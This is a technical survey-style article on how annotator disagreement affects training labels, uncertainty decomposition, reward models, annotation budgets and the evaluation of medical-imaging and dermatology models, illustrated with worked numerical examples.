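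The size of the set is the greatest average distance between any two annotators' distributions. If each annotator always gives the same label to the same input, this is the largest disagreement rate between any two annotators, which one can measure directly. With ten annotators who all label the same inputs, about 375 inputs are enough to estimate this rate to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. The worst-case error is at least half this rate, because a model can't agree with both annotators on the inputs where they differ.

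On the four scans, the largest disagreement rate is 0.5 whether one doctor or two cast the dissenting votes, but the effect on training differs. With two dissenters, the majority diagnosis disagrees with each of them on one scan in four, and no model has a lower worst-case error. With one dissenter, the majority diagnosis disagrees with that doctor on half the scans. A model can reduce this to a quarter by matching the dissenter on either B or C, but it would then disagree with each of the other four doctors on a quarter of the scans, and its average error would rise from 0.10 to 0.25.

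That trade-off may be reasonable if the dissenter represents a minority whose views should count, or is the only specialist in the group, but it is a poor one if the dissenter is careless. The method doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Random errors also make the set look larger than it is. Two annotators who each give the wrong answer at random 20 per cent of the time disagree on 32 per cent of inputs, even though their label distributions are identical and so the distance between them is 0. Venkatesh and colleagues present the observed disagreement rate as a cautious upper limit on the set's size when annotators answer at random. But for this noise model they say the rate equals the set's size, which contradicts their own definition.

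Venkatesh and colleagues also show that how much disagreement matters depends on which inputs a model will receive. If a hospital received only scans like B and C, the lone dissenter would differ from the other doctors on every scan instead of half of them. So far they have tested the theory only on artificial data, where it held, and have not shown that it improves a real classifier.

### Ambiguity or the model's own ignorance

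A model may output 0.5 because people are evenly divided on the input, or because it cannot correctly classify an input on which everyone agrees. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. More training data or a better model can reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of X-rays of injured bones. Suppose a model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a cast is needed for each X-ray in a large group. Either every X-ray is truly ambiguous, or half clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't, but the model fails to separate them. With one label per X-ray, half the labels are "cast" in either case. A second independent label for each X-ray distinguishes the cases, because the two labels disagree half the time in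 the first and never in the second.

The same reasoning gives exact figures for the four scans. Consider a model that can't tell them apart and outputs 0.5 for each. If a doctor drawn at random reads a scan, and then a second doctor independently drawn from the same five does so, both say "disease" with probability

(1² + 0.8² + 0.2² + 0²)/4 = 0.42

If two votes on the same scan were unrelated, the probability that both are yes would be 0.5² = 0.25. The actual probability is 0.17 higher. This excess is the variance of the share of yes votes across the scans, and it measures what the model is missing. A yes-or-no vote with probability 0.5 has a total variance of 0.25, and the remaining 0.08 comes from disagreement between doctors.

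| Measure | Total uncertainty | Ambiguity | Model's ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.361 | 0.639 |

Measured as entropy, total uncertainty is H(Y), ambiguity is H(Y|X), and the ignorance of a model that can't distinguish the scans is I(X;Y). Two labels per input are enough to estimate the variance figures without bias, but not the entropy figures. Ahdritz and colleagues show that k labels per input are enough to estimate the averages of the vote shares' powers up to the k-th, and that the error in approximating the full set of vote shares shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

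Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this into a training method. Their model predicts two annotators' answers to the same input and can look at the first answer while predicting the second. If it already knows the label distribution, the first answer tells it nothing new. If looking changes its prediction, it was missing something about the input. For a class y, the measure of ignorance is

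V = p(y) × [p(y again | y) − p(y)]

A model that can't distinguish the four scans gives "disease" a probability of 0.5. Given one vote for disease, it should raise this to 0.42/0.5 = 0.84, so V = 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.5) = 0.17, as before.

Johnson and colleagues proved that this gives the right answer on average if the model is calibrated on pairs, meaning each pair of answers occurs as often as the model predicts. V then equals the average squared error of the model's probability. The guarantee applies to a group of inputs that the model treats alike, not to each input separately.

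The researchers trained on CIFAR-10N, which has three labels for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and then tested the method on CIFAR-10H. Each method had to estimate the squared error of its own probabilities. The researchers could check these estimates because CIFAR-10H has about 51 votes per picture, which give a good approximation of the label distribution. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each picture.

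| Method | CIFAR-10H, estimated error | CIFAR-10H, actual error | Harder version, estimated error | Harder version, actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume one true label per picture | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, modified network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

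The method in the first row assumes that every picture has one true label, so it attributes all uncertainty to the model, and its estimate of the model's error is two to four times too high. The ensemble underestimates the error because it measures disagreement between networks, and networks that make the same mistake agree with one another. Its estimate stayed at 0.014 when the actual error nearly tripled. All the methods trained on the same two labels per picture at a time, so the pair models' advantage came from keeping the two labels together. Doing so didn't reduce accuracy, which was 94.9 per cent for both the ensemble and the better pair model.

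A single label per input can't replace the pair, because using it twice would teach the model that the second answer always matches the first. V would then equal the total variance, p(1 − p), and all ambiguity would be mistaken for ignorance. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar result for predicting pairs of numerical outcomes and concludes that separating the two kinds of uncertainty from single outcomes requires assumptions about how the data are generated. Ensembles and Bayesian methods make such assumptions, and their estimates can be wrong when the assumptions are wrong.

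Some newer definitions have the same problem. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) considers models that output a distribution over probabilities. It calls such a model epistemically calibrated if, among inputs that receive the same distribution, the share of positive labels equals the distribution's mean. One label per input is enough to check this, but the check doesn't test whether the distribution's spread is right. In the X-ray example, a model that is certain the chance is 50 per cent would pass in both situations.

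Only some inputs need several labels. Ahdritz and colleagues show how to start with an ordinary model trained on single labels, group the inputs that get the same prediction, and collect repeated labels only for a sample from each group. By their formula, a yes-or-no task needs about 1,000 scans per group, with two readings each, to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence.

The readings must be independent, so a second doctor can't have seen the first one's answer. The Gleason annotators, who worked from existing grades, would not fully meet this condition. Some labels can't be repeated at all, such as whether a patient recovered, because each patient has only one observed outcome.

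### Preference labels for language models

Developers of chatbots often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

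Suppose 60 per cent of people always prefer a short answer and 40 per cent always prefer a long one. A reward model fits their choices best when it scores the short answer ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher than the long one. It would learn the same difference if everyone were nearly indifferent and picked the short answer 60 per cent of the time. In both cases, a chatbot that maximises the score gives short answers to everyone. Replacing each choice with the majority's preference makes this worse, because the difference in scores then grows without limit. The disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 shows that such conflicts are common.

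A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range can mean that some people like the answer and others dislike it. A developer could then favour answers that few people would rate very low, even if those answers have a slightly lower average score.

Two different people agree on the short or long answer 52 per cent of the time whether the population is divided or everyone is indifferent, so labels from a second annotator don't distinguish these cases. Repeated choices by the same person do, because people with firm preferences would repeat their choice every time, while indifferent people would do so only 52 per cent of the time. Preference data therefore need annotator identities as well as several labels per comparison.

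### More labels or more inputs

With a fixed budget, every additional label on an old input means one fewer new input. Which is better depends on what the labels are for. Suppose the aim is to estimate an average, such as the overall share of "disease" verdicts. With n inputs and m labels each, the variance of the estimate is

(variance between inputs)/n + (variance within inputs)/(nm)

For a large collection of scans like the four in the example, these variances are 0.17 and 0.08. One label for each of 1,000 scans gives a variance of 0.00025. The same number of labels spread over 200 scans, five for each, gives 0.00093, almost four times as much. If only the labels cost money, one label per input is always best for this purpose.

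The answer changes when inputs are expensive. If obtaining a new input costs c times as much as a label, the best number of labels per input is

m = √(c × variance within inputs / variance between inputs)

If a new scan costs as much as ten readings, the best number of readings per patient for these scans is about 2.2. Rare diseases, costly scans and high disagreement among annotators therefore justify more readings.

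A classifier's accuracy also usually improves more with extra inputs than with repeated labels, because a network can learn from similar inputs what it would otherwise learn from the repeats. Peterson and colleagues used about 460,000 votes on 9,000 pictures in each training run and reached 84.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Johnson and colleagues started with 150,000 labels on 50,000 pictures, added some of the CIFAR-10H votes, and reached 93 to 95 per cent with most of their methods. The comparison is rough because the networks and test pictures differed, but the gap in accuracy is about ten times the gain from soft labels in the first study.

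Multiple labels per input are worth paying for when the goal is the label distribution itself, or when a model must report whether people would disagree. In these cases, inputs with one label each cannot replace repeated labels without further assumptions, however many inputs there are. It often makes sense to collect one label for most inputs and several for a random sample used for calibration and testing.

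Carefully choosing which inputs to label may help only a little. Inoshita and Ueno compared three ways of selecting texts for labelling, in 20 rounds of 500 texts each. Picking the texts with the most uncertain predictions gave an average accuracy of 45.8 per cent, against 45.4 per cent for random selection. Picking those with the highest estimated model ignorance gave an accuracy of between 8 and 30 per cent, apparently because it selected too many texts from rare classes.

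Cheap labels from language models can also make an annotation budget go further. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked three language models for the probability of each category in news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They used these probabilities to estimate how the categories varied between sources, regions or years, and corrected the estimates with a small random sample of human labels. When the correction method learned from the human labels how to use the model's output, the estimates had 8 to 21 per cent less error than estimates from the same human labels alone.

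Keeping the full probabilities also reduced the error compared with keeping only the most likely category, by 0.6 to 4.1 per cent with the learned correction and by 3.4 to 20.8 per cent with a simpler correction that used the model's output directly. Without any human labels, the full probabilities were better in only five of nine comparisons. A language model's soft labels can therefore make a few human labels more useful, but they can't reliably replace them.

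## Judging models when the reference labels are uncertain

A model trained on noisy labels can become more accurate than those labels, as the networks trained on mislabelled digits did. A test set with the same errors would hide this, because the model would lose marks for correctly labelling inputs that the annotator got wrong. The meaning of a test score therefore depends on how the test labels were made.

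### How test labels are made

Medical researchers compare a model with a reference standard. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (Chen, Mermel and Liu, 2021) defines this standard as the best available way of establishing whether a patient has a condition. In practice, the standard is usually a vote, a decision by an adjudicator or a discussion group, or outside evidence such as a biopsy.

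A majority vote hides how close the vote was. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* that an image that 6 of 10 experts call positive gets the same label as one that all 10 call positive. The label can also depend on who was on the panel. If 60 per cent of all doctors would see disease in a scan, the majority of three random doctors says "disease" with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. Two such panels would give the scan the same label 54 per cent of the time.

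Some test sets use an adjudicator, who decides when two doctors disagree. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that the adjudicator's label is just one more opinion. The arithmetic supports this if the adjudicator, like the other doctors, says "disease" for the same scan with probability 0.6. The first two doctors both say "disease" with probability 0.36 and disagree with probability 0.48, so the final label is "disease" with probability 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.648, the same as with a majority vote of three. An adjudicator improves on that vote only if they are more skilled or have better evidence.

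Discussion can correct slips when one doctor points out something another missed, but it can't supply information that nobody has. When Stutz and colleagues showed two dermatologists some of the most disputed cases in a skin dataset, they attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and little of it to annotators' mistakes. The agreed label also hides the doctors' initial disagreement unless someone records their first answers.

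A biopsy adds evidence that the photograph lacks, so it can overturn even a panel's unanimous diagnosis. But Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases in three Spanish hospitals in which agreement on the tissue had a kappa of only about 0.5. Doctors also tend to biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so a test set of biopsied cases leaves out much of what a dermatologist sees.

### Scoring against ranked diagnoses

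Dermatologists often give a ranked list of possible conditions. Stutz and colleagues developed a way to score models against such lists without reducing the lists to one label. In their data, each case had lists from several dermatologists, who chose from 419 conditions and could rank some equally.

The usual method, inverse rank normalisation, gives a doctor's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Conditions with the same rank split the points. Each condition's share of all the points is its estimated probability, and the condition with the largest share becomes the reference label. Top-3 accuracy, which Rikhye and colleagues also used, is the proportion of cases in which the reference label is among the model's top three diagnoses.

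Suppose three doctors see a photograph of a rash. The first writes "eczema, then psoriasis", the second "psoriasis", and the third "ringworm, then psoriasis". If a first choice counts for 1 point and a second choice for half a point, psoriasis gets 2 points and the other two conditions get 1 each, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The reference label is psoriasis, although only one doctor put it first.

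Stutz and colleagues treat these shares as uncertain. They draw many sets of probabilities, which they call plausibilities, from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the shares. A parameter called reliability sets how closely the samples cluster around the shares and acts like a number of annotators. One sample for the rash might be 0.6 for psoriasis, 0.3 for eczema and 0.1 for ringworm, while another might be 0.35, 0.2 and 0.45, which puts ringworm first.

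A model's uncertainty-adjusted accuracy on a case is the proportion of samples whose leading condition is on the model's list. If model A lists psoriasis and eczema, and model B lists eczema and ringworm, model A scores higher when psoriasis leads in more samples than ringworm does.

| Reliability | Samples led by psoriasis | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
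| 8 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row is the ordinary score, which assumes complete trust in the doctors. The second column is the case's annotation certainty, the proportion of samples in which the most common top diagnosis ranks first. Even when it reaches 1, the estimated probability of psoriasis is only 0.5. Annotation certainty therefore measures how settled the leading diagnosis is, not how likely the patient is to have it.

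Stutz and colleagues also calculate set accuracy, which takes the other plausible conditions into account by requiring the model's list to match the sample's leading conditions exactly, in any order. At a reliability of 4, model A's score for the rash drops from 0.81 to 0.44. Average overlap is less strict and gives partial credit for the conditions the two lists share.

The researchers' second method, the Plackett–Luce model, describes how doctors produce their lists, whereas inverse rank points are just a convention. It assumes that a doctor picks conditions one at a time, choosing at random from those left in proportion to their plausibilities. With plausibilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the first doctor's list has probability 0.25 × 0.5/0.75 = 0.17. The method favours plausibilities that make all the doctors' lists likely. For this rash the best fit is 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23, close to the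 shares from the points.

Stutz and colleagues tested four classifiers with both methods. In at least a quarter of the cases, annotation certainty was well below 1. At medium reliability, top-3 accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable samples, and the ordinary score was typically too high. Set accuracy was much lower than top-3 accuracy and changed the classifiers' ranking, so a developer could choose a different model depending on the measure.

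In one of their cases, six dermatologists disagreed about a lesion. The main candidates were haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma. By my count under the usual rule, haemangioma gets 2.83 points and melanoma 2.33, so a single reference label would say haemangioma and hide the disagreement.

Two models that both list haemangioma therefore get full marks, even if one leaves out melanoma. With sampled plausibilities, the model that left out melanoma scored 0.70 or 0.52, depending on the method, and the model that listed both scored 1 or 0.99.

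The adjusted scores have limits. Nobody knows the right reliability value, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of them. They also assume that doctors answer independently once the plausibilities are fixed, so a mistake shared by most of the panel counts as strong evidence for the wrong answer. Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk raised annotation certainty, but many cases still had no clear category. A figure such as "accuracy on high-risk cases" therefore depends on which cases the evaluator counts as high-risk.

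### Ranking models with vote shares

When a task has only two classes, a score such as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, can use the vote shares directly. In the soft version that Lionetti and colleagues recommend, a case with a vote share of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a positive case and 0.2 of a negative one:

soft AUC = Σ pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / (n₊n₋)

Here p is a case's vote share for the positive class, and the sum runs over all pairs in which the model ranks case j above case i. The terms n₊ and n₋ are the total positive and negative shares.

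This can change which of two models scores higher. Suppose five doctors vote 5–0, 3–2, 2–3 and 0–5 for disease on four new scans, E to H. One model ranks them E, G, F, H, and another ranks them F, E, H, G. Against majority labels, the first has an AUC of 0.75 and the second has an AUC of 1. With the vote shares, the first scores 0.79 and the second 0.64. The first model's only mistake was to swap F and G, which the doctors could barely separate. The second ranked F above E, which every doctor called diseased, and ranked H, which every doctor called healthy, above G.

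Even the ideal order scores only 0.84 here, so soft and ordinary scores aren't comparable in size. The paper also gives a second form of the formula that pairs each case with itself. This adds the same amount to every model's score, so it doesn't change how the models rank.

Lionetti and colleagues compared four image networks on nine tasks, covering features of skin lesions and findings in chest X-rays. On several tasks, the best network changed between ordinary and soft scores, and VGG-16, an old design, came first on some of them. The squared correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from 0.983 down to 0.465. In a separate test of methods for finding wrong labels, the same method came first on both an ordinary measure and the soft one, but the method that ranked second on the ordinary measure ranked near last on the soft one.

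With only four networks per task, small differences can change the ranking, and each correlation is computed from just four points. The researchers also resampled the annotations and found that soft scores gave more stable rankings. That is a reason to prefer soft scores for comparing models, but a stable ranking can still be wrong if the annotators make the same error.

### What a high score requires

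Elangovan and colleagues argue that experts can score highly only where the reference label is nearly certain. If 60 per cent of doctors choose the majority answer on each of 100 cases, another doctor from the same group should match it on about 60 of them, and the chance of matching it on at least 80 is about 1 in 60,000. If 90 per cent choose the majority answer, that chance is 99 per cent. Guessing at random between two answers gives an expected score of 50 per cent, not far below the 60 per cent expected of a doctor when 60 per cent agree.

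One test used 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists set the reference labels, and three others read the same images. The other three matched the label 95 per cent of the time on average when the first five were unanimous, but only 63 per cent when the five had split three to two.

Disagreement among the radiologists also hid weaknesses in the AI models. For tubes, wires and other devices visible in the X-ray, the radiologists' F1 score was 0.98 on unanimous cases, and the GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 models were more than 22 points behind. When the radiologists split three to two, their score dropped to 0.72, while the models stayed at about 0.76. An overall average can make a weak model look as good as a doctor, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement.

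Rare conditions lower F1 further. If 1 per cent of cases are positive and doctors match the majority 90 per cent of the time, only about 8 per cent of a doctor's positive answers will match a positive reference label. Errors on the other 99 per cent of cases far outnumber the true positives.

This limit applies to individual doctors. A model that always gives the most common answer can exceed both this limit and the agreement between annotators. If 60 per cent of all radiologists would report a finding, such a model would match the majority vote of a panel of five 68 per cent of the time, while a randomly chosen radiologist would match it only 54 per cent of the time.

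A test can be useful even when scores are low. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, board-certified dermatologists included the reference diagnosis among their three suggestions for only 38 per cent of images. Primary care physicians did so for 19 per cent, so the test still clearly separated the two groups.

### Calibration when annotators disagree

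Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping predictions with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this error can be above zero even when a model's predicted probabilities exactly match the distribution of its annotators' labels.

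A model that outputs the vote shares for scans A to D from the earlier sections (1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0) has a confidence of 1 in its chosen answer on two scans and 0.8 on the other two. It is always correct when scored against majority labels, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.2 on the disputed scans, and its calibration error over all four scans is 0.1. A model that gave the same answers with full confidence would have an error of 0. Scoring against randomly drawn votes would remove the problem, because doctors agree with the first model's answers on the disputed scans 80 per cent of the time, which matches its confidence.

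Baan and colleagues found the same effect in about 1,500 sentence pairs with 100 votes each. Predictions equal to the vote shares had a calibration error of 0.25 when scored against the majority label, while RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task, had an error of only 0.14. The pairs came from a pool with borderline agreement, so the effect would be smaller on ordinary data.

They then applied temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's predictions more or less confident by the same rule. RoBERTa's calibration error fell to 0.03, which is nearly perfect by that measure, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The adjustment reduced the largest errors but worsened some predictions that had closely matched the votes.

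Baan and colleagues propose measuring that distance for every input, along with differences in entropy and in the order of the classes. This needs many votes per input. If 80 per cent of doctors would see disease in a scan and three of them vote, even a model that outputs exactly 0.8 will miss the observed share by 0.20 on average.

Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, address a different problem, in which each input has one true yes-or-no label and annotators sometimes get it wrong. Let a be the probability that an annotator says yes when the truth is no, and b the probability of yes when the truth is yes. They replace each answer A, recorded as 1 or 0, with

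U = (A − a)/(b − a)

Suppose an annotator reports disease in 10 per cent of healthy scans (a = 0.1) and 80 per cent of diseased ones (b = 0.8), and a calibrated model gives a group of scans a 0.9 probability of disease. The annotator will report disease in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73 per cent of the group, which makes the model look overconfident. Subtracting a from each answer (1 for disease, 0 for no disease) and dividing by b − a corrects the average to (0.73 − 0.1)/0.7 = 0.9, which matches the model. Each corrected answer is either 1.29 or −0.14, so only the average can be read as a probability.

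The correction assumes that an annotator's error rates depend on the true class but not on the model's score. Estimating unknown error rates also requires the assumptions of the Dawid–Skene model, including that annotators err independently. The estimation needs only two annotators, instead of three, if researchers can split the inputs by score into groups with different shares of positive cases.

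On four real tabular datasets with simulated annotators, adjusting models to fit the annotators' raw answers worsened average calibration in 11 of 12 comparisons. For income predictions, calibration error rose from 6.6 to 9.2 percentage points, while the corrected version of the same adjustment reduced it to 0.8. Even with the correction, one type of adjustment worsened calibration on one dataset.

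Hanada and Futami also used the CIFAR-10N labels to separate animals from vehicles. Fitting the model to the annotators' average answer reduced the error against those answers from 2.8 points to 0.45, but increased the error against the original CIFAR-10 labels. The corrected adjustment reduced the error against the original labels but increased it against the annotators' answers. Nobody had checked whether the assumptions held for these annotators, and the assumptions often fail on difficult images, where people make more mistakes and models are less confident.

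The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a collection contains only scans like B and C, so that doctors appear to be 80 per cent accurate. A model that outputs 0.8 for scan B matches the doctors. The correction turns their 80 per cent into (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1, and by that standard the same model is 20 points too cautious. The correction is right if the dissenting doctors made mistakes, and wrong if the scans are truly ambiguous.

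### Comparing a model with a doctor

A doctor who helped set the reference label has an advantage over a model, because the doctor's own vote is part of that label. This advantage disappears if only the other doctors set the label, and both the model and the left-out doctor are scored against it.

Dolphin and Knowles did this in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), using 78 cases that three dermatologists had diagnosed from patients' own photographs. They left out each dermatologist in turn, which gave 234 comparisons, and allowed each model only as many diagnoses as that dermatologist had listed. The table shows how often the models and the left-out dermatologists agreed with the other two dermatologists when the models saw only the photographs.

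| Measure of agreement | Dermatologist left out | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis that either colleague listed | 74.4% | 68.4% | 56.8% | 55.1% |
| First choice that either colleague listed | 58.1% | 55.1% | 43.2% | 34.2% |
| Any diagnosis that both colleagues listed | 30.8% | 30.8% | 24.8% | 19.2% |
| First choice equal to the colleagues' combined first choice | 28.6% | 29.1% | 21.8% | 17.1% |

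The best model matched the dermatologists on the two strictest measures and trailed them by 3 to 6 points on the others. The models tested were low- and mid-priced, so AI could do at least this well. Including details such as the patient's age and symptoms raised Claude's agreement and lowered Gemini's on every measure. The models' confidence ratings were too high and barely reflected how difficult a case was.

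With only 78 cases, a rate of about 30 per cent has a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so there could be a real difference in either direction even though the scores are equal. Claude's score is also somewhat too low, because about a tenth of its diagnoses did not match any of the dataset's categories and were counted as wrong.

The cases were also unusually hard because of how they were selected. The public dataset merges the three doctors' diagnoses into one list, so Dolphin and Knowles had to separate them. Each doctor's diagnoses run from most to least confident, so they took a rise in confidence as the start of the next doctor's list. This method identified all three lists in only 78 of 318 usable cases, and it favoured cases in which doctors had listed several diagnoses with falling confidence. As seen with the chest X-rays, such disputed cases tend to narrow the gap between doctors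 and models.

Matching a typical colleague is also easier than matching the best. The ASCO Post's *Expert dermatologists outperform AI foundation models in real world skin cancer diagnosis* describes a study by Anriot and colleagues with 652 physicians and 1,117 standardised cases. An AI model outperformed less experienced clinicians but did worse than expert dermatologists. Averaging over all doctors would hide this difference.

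### Prediction sets for ambiguous inputs

Conformal prediction is a standard way to have a model return a set of diagnoses, rather than just one, with a guaranteed chance of including the right label. With 99 labelled calibration cases and a target of 90 per cent, the threshold is the tenth smallest of the probabilities that the model gave to those cases' labels. The set for a new case contains every diagnosis whose probability is at least that high. The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, provided the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases.

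The coverage guarantee applies only to the type of label used for calibration. On scans A to D, a set containing just the majority diagnosis includes the majority label every time but a randomly chosen doctor's diagnosis only 90 per cent of the time. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, measured this gap on photographs of skin conditions. They calibrated the sets on the panel's leading diagnoses to reach 72 per cent coverage. Against labels that reflected the experts' full range of diagnoses, coverage fell short by 10 per cent on average.

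One remedy is to draw labels for each calibration case from the experts' estimated probabilities and calculate the threshold from those labels. With one draw per case, the usual guarantee holds, but the threshold varies with the labels drawn. Using several draws per case makes the threshold more stable, but the proof then guarantees only 80 per cent coverage for a 90 per cent target, because repeated copies of a case are not independent. In the reported experiments, coverage stayed close to 90 per cent.

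Stutz and colleagues can recover almost the full guarantee by setting aside part of the calibration data for a further correction. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) replaces the underlying statistical test and guarantees the full 90 per cent with several draws.

Even then, the guarantee is an average over all cases. The set for a disputed lesion may leave out a condition that several doctors named, as long as sets for clearer cases make up for it. The guarantee also covers the labels that experts would give, which may not include the patient's disease.

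### When the outcome can be confirmed

All these methods treat the experts' opinions as the target, which is a mistake when better evidence exists. Experts can share an error, as the dermatologists did on the difficult skin lesions, and a model that made the right diagnosis would then get a lower score for disagreeing with them.

Adjusting for uncertainty would not fix this. Suppose five of six dermatologists call a lesion harmless, one calls it melanoma, and a biopsy confirms melanoma. With the panel's reliability set to 6, the Dirichlet method gives a model that predicts "harmless" a score of 0.97 and a model that predicts "melanoma" 0.03. Cutting the reliability to a fifth of that raises the correct model's score only to 0.13. If the dermatologists had split three to three, both models would score 0.5, including the one that missed the cancer.

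The photograph may not contain enough evidence for any model to identify the melanoma reliably. Defenders of uncertainty-adjusted scores can rightly say that the model shouldn't have to be certain, but that doesn't require using the panel as the target. Suppose 100 lesions look alike in photographs and biopsies find melanoma in 20 of them. Cross-entropy against the biopsy results is lowest when the model gives each lesion a 0.2 probability of melanoma, whatever the dermatologists thought. Scoring against biopsies therefore favors a model that expresses its uncertainty accurately and still penalizes one that repeats the dermatologists' mistake.

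Many conditions are never confirmed by a test, since few doctors would biopsy an ordinary rash. For some labels, such as whether a post is offensive, no test could settle the answer. A dermatology benchmark could use biopsy results for the lesions that have them and the doctors' full lists of diagnoses for the rest, if it reports the two scores separately. Combining them would mix how often a model is right with how often it agrees with doctors.
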